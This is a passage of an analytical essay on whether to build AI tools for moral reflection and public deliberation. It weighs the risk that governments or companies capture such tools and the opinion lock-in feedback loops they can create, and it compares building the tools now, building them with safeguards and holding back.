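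Finnveden discusses Tom Davidson's proposal for training such an aid. Researchers would look for kinds of argument that persuade people equally well whether the conclusion is true or false, and train AI systems to point them out. Moral questions have no agreed answers to check against, but Finnveden hopes that what works on factual questions would also work on moral ones. For example, an appeal to fear that misleads people about crime figures probably also misleads them about punishment.

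Getting better at spotting bad arguments would help people less against a one-sided selection of sound ones. Whoever controls the tool they use to improve could also capture it, so that it makes them better at spotting bad arguments in general but leaves them blind to its own slant. They might then trust the tool more because they had noticed their own improvement.

Suspicion can also go too far. *On Epistemic Domination* (Blog of the APA, 2025) argues that attention to who controls the flow of evidence weakens propaganda but "can tip easily into paranoia". Some people who reject climate science, for example, imagine scientific institutions as a single body that manipulates evidence for its own ends. According to the essay, more openness and more emphasis on how much individual scientists' interests differ should reduce this scepticism. People who treated every deliberation tool as captured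 would avoid capture but lose all of B.

The third and most ambitious reply comes from Rose Hadshar (2026), who argues in *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration* that tools that improve understanding could stop people from seizing power. A would-be autocrat often needs a majority in a referendum or a legislature, and voters who understand their own interests will not provide one unless they would benefit. Courts and legislatures also respond to public opinion. If American voters could see that a better-funded Congress was in their interests, Congress would be more likely to increase its own funding. Judges would be more likely to resist a president if everyone recognized that the president was trying to seize power.

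Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, points to history as well. Some research finds that governments sliding toward autocracy usually restrict free expression and civil society first, though other scholars think they start with the courts. She also thinks many of the benefits do not require everyone to take part. Journalists with better investigative tools could inform everyone else, and a reflection tool could matter a great deal even if only a handful of key decision-makers used it.

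She wrote the note in half an hour and deliberately argued only in favour, but it names two situations in which public understanding would not be enough. A government could become powerful enough to ignore its unpopularity, or it could collude with powerful companies against the public. Understanding one's interests is also different from moral reflection, since a majority may understand that it gains from treating a minority badly.

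If Hadshar is right, B is larger than it first appeared. But a tool that can protect a country from a would-be autocrat can do more harm if the autocrat captures it, so L grows too. If both double, the second person's break-even chance stays at 10%, but p probably rises because the tool has become a more valuable target. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that she worries about powerful people deliberately undermining the tools others use to make sense of events. Narrow adoption has a similar drawback, since someone trying to capture a tool used by six ministers would have to steer only six people.

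Her argument is therefore a strong reason to want honest tools, but a much weaker reason to accept one whose honesty nobody can check.

### Conditions that reinforce themselves

In *AI for epistemics the good the bad and the ugly*, published in April 2026, Forethought argues that early conditions could have very long-lasting effects, for better or worse. People with good information and reasoning tools can recognize what would improve their reasoning further, so they get better tools, while people with poor ones find this harder, especially if someone is working against them. Forethought cites the Scientific Revolution and the Enlightenment as cases of good reasoning spreading this way.

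AI adds some feedback loops of its own. Developers train new models partly on text that earlier models wrote, so errors and slants can pass from one generation to the next. Marchal and colleagues warn that this could contaminate the primary sources that both people and AI systems rely on. The first widely used tools also shape what people expect, which affects what companies can sell later. If people get used to advisers that always agree with them, companies may find few customers for a tool that raises objections.

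*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models one such loop mathematically. Many users are trying to estimate the same unknown quantity, and each keeps gathering evidence. An AI adviser learns from all their opinions and tells them its conclusion. The users treat the adviser as an independent source, but its conclusion partly reflects their own opinions, so they count the same evidence twice. The adviser then learns from their inflated confidence and passes it on again.

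Let n be the number of users, a the weight the adviser gives to each user's opinion, and b the weight each user gives to the adviser's, where 1 means as much weight as one's own. Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone's beliefs eventually reach the truth if

n × a × b ≤ 1

and settle on something false if the product is greater than 1. With 100 users and both weights at 0.1, the product is exactly 1. If both weights rise to 0.2, it is 4, so confidence comes back four times as strong after each trip through the adviser. New evidence arrives at a steady rate and cannot keep up.

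Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people with a language model and had them repeatedly consult an adviser that knew the whole group's opinions. On one question, about the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the group began in two opposed camps but held almost the same view after 200 rounds. In real conversations with ChatGPT, they found that the variety of ideas in users' messages dropped suddenly after some new models were released and stayed lower, though in other cases it grew.

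The model leaves out much that would help people recover. Its users never talk to one another or realize that the adviser is repeating their own views. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge three opposing forces: fact-checking, AI abilities that do not come from human opinion, and people's tendency to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. They leave open whether these are stronger than the forces in the model.

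The model doesn't include a controller either, but it suggests when one would have the most influence. Above the threshold, the earliest opinions matter most because the loop keeps amplifying them. A ministry that slanted the adviser in its first months could therefore affect the opinions everyone ended up with, even if it stopped long before anyone investigated.

Forethought expects some natural limits on how good or bad things can get. Improvement is limited because anyone can know only so much about a complicated world, and decline is limited because people are not infinitely suggestible and can learn from other countries and communities. But people and institutions adapt at human speed, and AI may change their circumstances much faster. Forethought also thinks runaway decline may be more likely than runaway improvement. People can drift into closed bubbles faster than governments respond,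 whereas a good tool such as source-tracing may stay useful even after politicians learn to use subtler language.

Recovery could be especially hard in ethics. Finnveden points out that people whose moral deliberation has gone wrong may no longer agree with outsiders about which kinds of deliberation to trust. Some may even ask their AI assistants to shield them from views they find reprehensible but which may be right, making it impossible for them to change their minds.

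An experiment in China gives some reason to hope for recovery. For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave students access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. Access alone did not lead the students to seek out politically sensitive information. But when they were also given temporary incentives to read uncensored news, many kept reading it after the incentives ended. According to SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, students newly exposed to this news became 42.4% more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong and more pessimistic about China's economy and government.

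So people who have lived with controlled information for years can recover from it, but an honest alternative may not help until somebody encourages them to try it. A captured tool would be unlikely to recommend one, and a controller with enough power could stop anyone else from doing so. Learning about protests is also easier than revising one's values. The experiment supports a lower L for countries with a free press and independent groups that can prompt people to look elsewhere, but it is much weaker evidence for a lower L in a closed community.

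### Who gets good tools first

If early conditions matter this much, the order in which people get access matters too. In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Finnveden wants powerful reasoning tools to reach many people quickly. If the tools are powerful enough, AI companies, governments and opposition parties could essentially need to get them at about the same time, so that each can check how the others use them.

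Suppose a government gets an excellent tool a year before the opposition. The government can use it to find the best arguments for its policies, predict which voters will accept them, and prepare answers to objections nobody has raised yet. Everything the government says may be true. The opposition will be slower to notice a slant in the government's public deliberation tool, and the government may use its lead to win an election before the opposition catches up. Forethought similarly worries that those with the best tools will use them to gain money and political success, then use both to stay ahead.

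A lead would also give people at the top a reason to keep good reasoning to themselves. Forethought describes two possible futures. In one, the leaders' AI systems learn from the same polluted information as everyone else's, so even people who think they control the story can no longer see clearly. In the other, leaders protect their own sources and keep the rest of the public confused indefinitely. Forethought does not know which is more likely. The second gives less reason to hope that controllers will eventually suffer from the confusion they cause and stop.

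Hadshar's point that a few well-placed users can be enough is hard to reconcile with Finnveden's wish for simultaneous access. Helping six ministers reflect on their values may improve their decisions, but it may also widen their lead over everyone else. It would be safer if the first few users included people with opposed interests, such as a minister, the shadow minister and a newspaper editor critical of both.

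The order in which the tools arrive also matters. Aids that trace sources or test models for bias make capture easier to detect, so it would be better for people to have them before they start relying on a tool for moral advice. But the advice tools may come first, because chatbots that give moral advice already exist, while an independent body to audit them would need years to earn a reputation.

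### Build now, build with safeguards, or hold back

The three main policies make different assumptions about the chance of capture, the size of the loss and whether people could reverse it.

| Policy | Chance of capture (p) | Loss from capture (L) | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | Low, or no higher than for the tools that would appear instead | Not much larger than B | People will notice capture and recover |
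| Build only with safeguards | Too high without safeguards, acceptable with them | Possibly very large | Safeguards help people detect capture and leave |
| Hold back | High or unknowable, even with safeguards | Very large | Capture may be permanent, but delay is not |

The best argument for building these tools now is that somebody else will build them anyway. Forethought doubts that early development makes misplaced trust more likely to become entrenched, since some tool will have the advantage of being first regardless. It adds that things might turn out worse if the people most worried about this risk left the field to others. Careful builders may also lose the advantage they have today. A good tool for judging disputed claims still requires editorial judgement and expertise, and responsible builders tend to have more of both. Once AI does most of the development, anyone with enough computing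 power could build a convincing one.

For the person who fears permanent error, a hurried tool with a 30% chance of capture was worth −20. Suppose a careless rival would build one with a 50% chance of capture, worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 90 = −40. If the rival is certain to step in when the careful builder holds back, building is better than holding back, and this remains true as long as the chance of the rival stepping in is above 50%.

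This argument is dangerous because every builder can make it, including the careless rival. It also depends on the better tool replacing the worse one. If people ended up using both, the hurried tool would add its own risk.

Building with safeguards usually lowers B as well as p. Enríquez and colleagues want people to approve anything AI writes on their behalf, to see several options instead of one recommendation, and to opt in to AI help. They would also add some friction so that people don't accept the AI's conclusions without effort. Such a tool is slower and less pleasant to use. Finnveden also suggests legal limits, such as a ban on paying other companies to make their AI speak well of you, and independent tests of whether a system gives different audiences contradictory answers.

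Suppose these measures cut the chance of capture from 30% to 8% and the value of honest reflection from 10 to 8. For the strict person, the tool is now worth 0.92 × 8 − 0.08 × 90 ≈ 0.2, so it barely passes. If the safeguards cut the chance of capture only to 9%, the tool would fail. Open tools and rival tools have known weaknesses, so a builder who adds safeguards cannot assume that p has fallen far enough. Safeguards that help people recover, such as letting them take their notes elsewhere, are valuable because they lower L even when p is uncertain.

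Holding back makes sense if even a well-protected tool would fail the strictest test. But it means losing the good an honest tool would have done in the meantime. Finnveden thinks this could be a lot, because societies may soon want good advice on hard moral questions, such as how to treat digital minds. Holding back also works only if others do the same. People already ask general-purpose chatbots for moral advice, so a charity that declines to build a better tool leaves them with those chatbots. A government can hold back more effectively, because it can decide not to give any tool a role in its own decisions.

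These policies can suit different tools. A reflection coach has a fairly low p and a small L if it runs on the user's own device, keeps its notes in a form other tools can read, and mostly asks questions. Builders could reasonably release one soon and improve it as people use it. A council that wants residents to deliberate with AI about social care should put safeguards in place first, because residents who distrust the tool cannot easily go elsewhere. A ministry that wants every citizen to use its tool before a referendum on assisted dying should wait until its opponents can inspect the tool and are content for their own supporters to use it.
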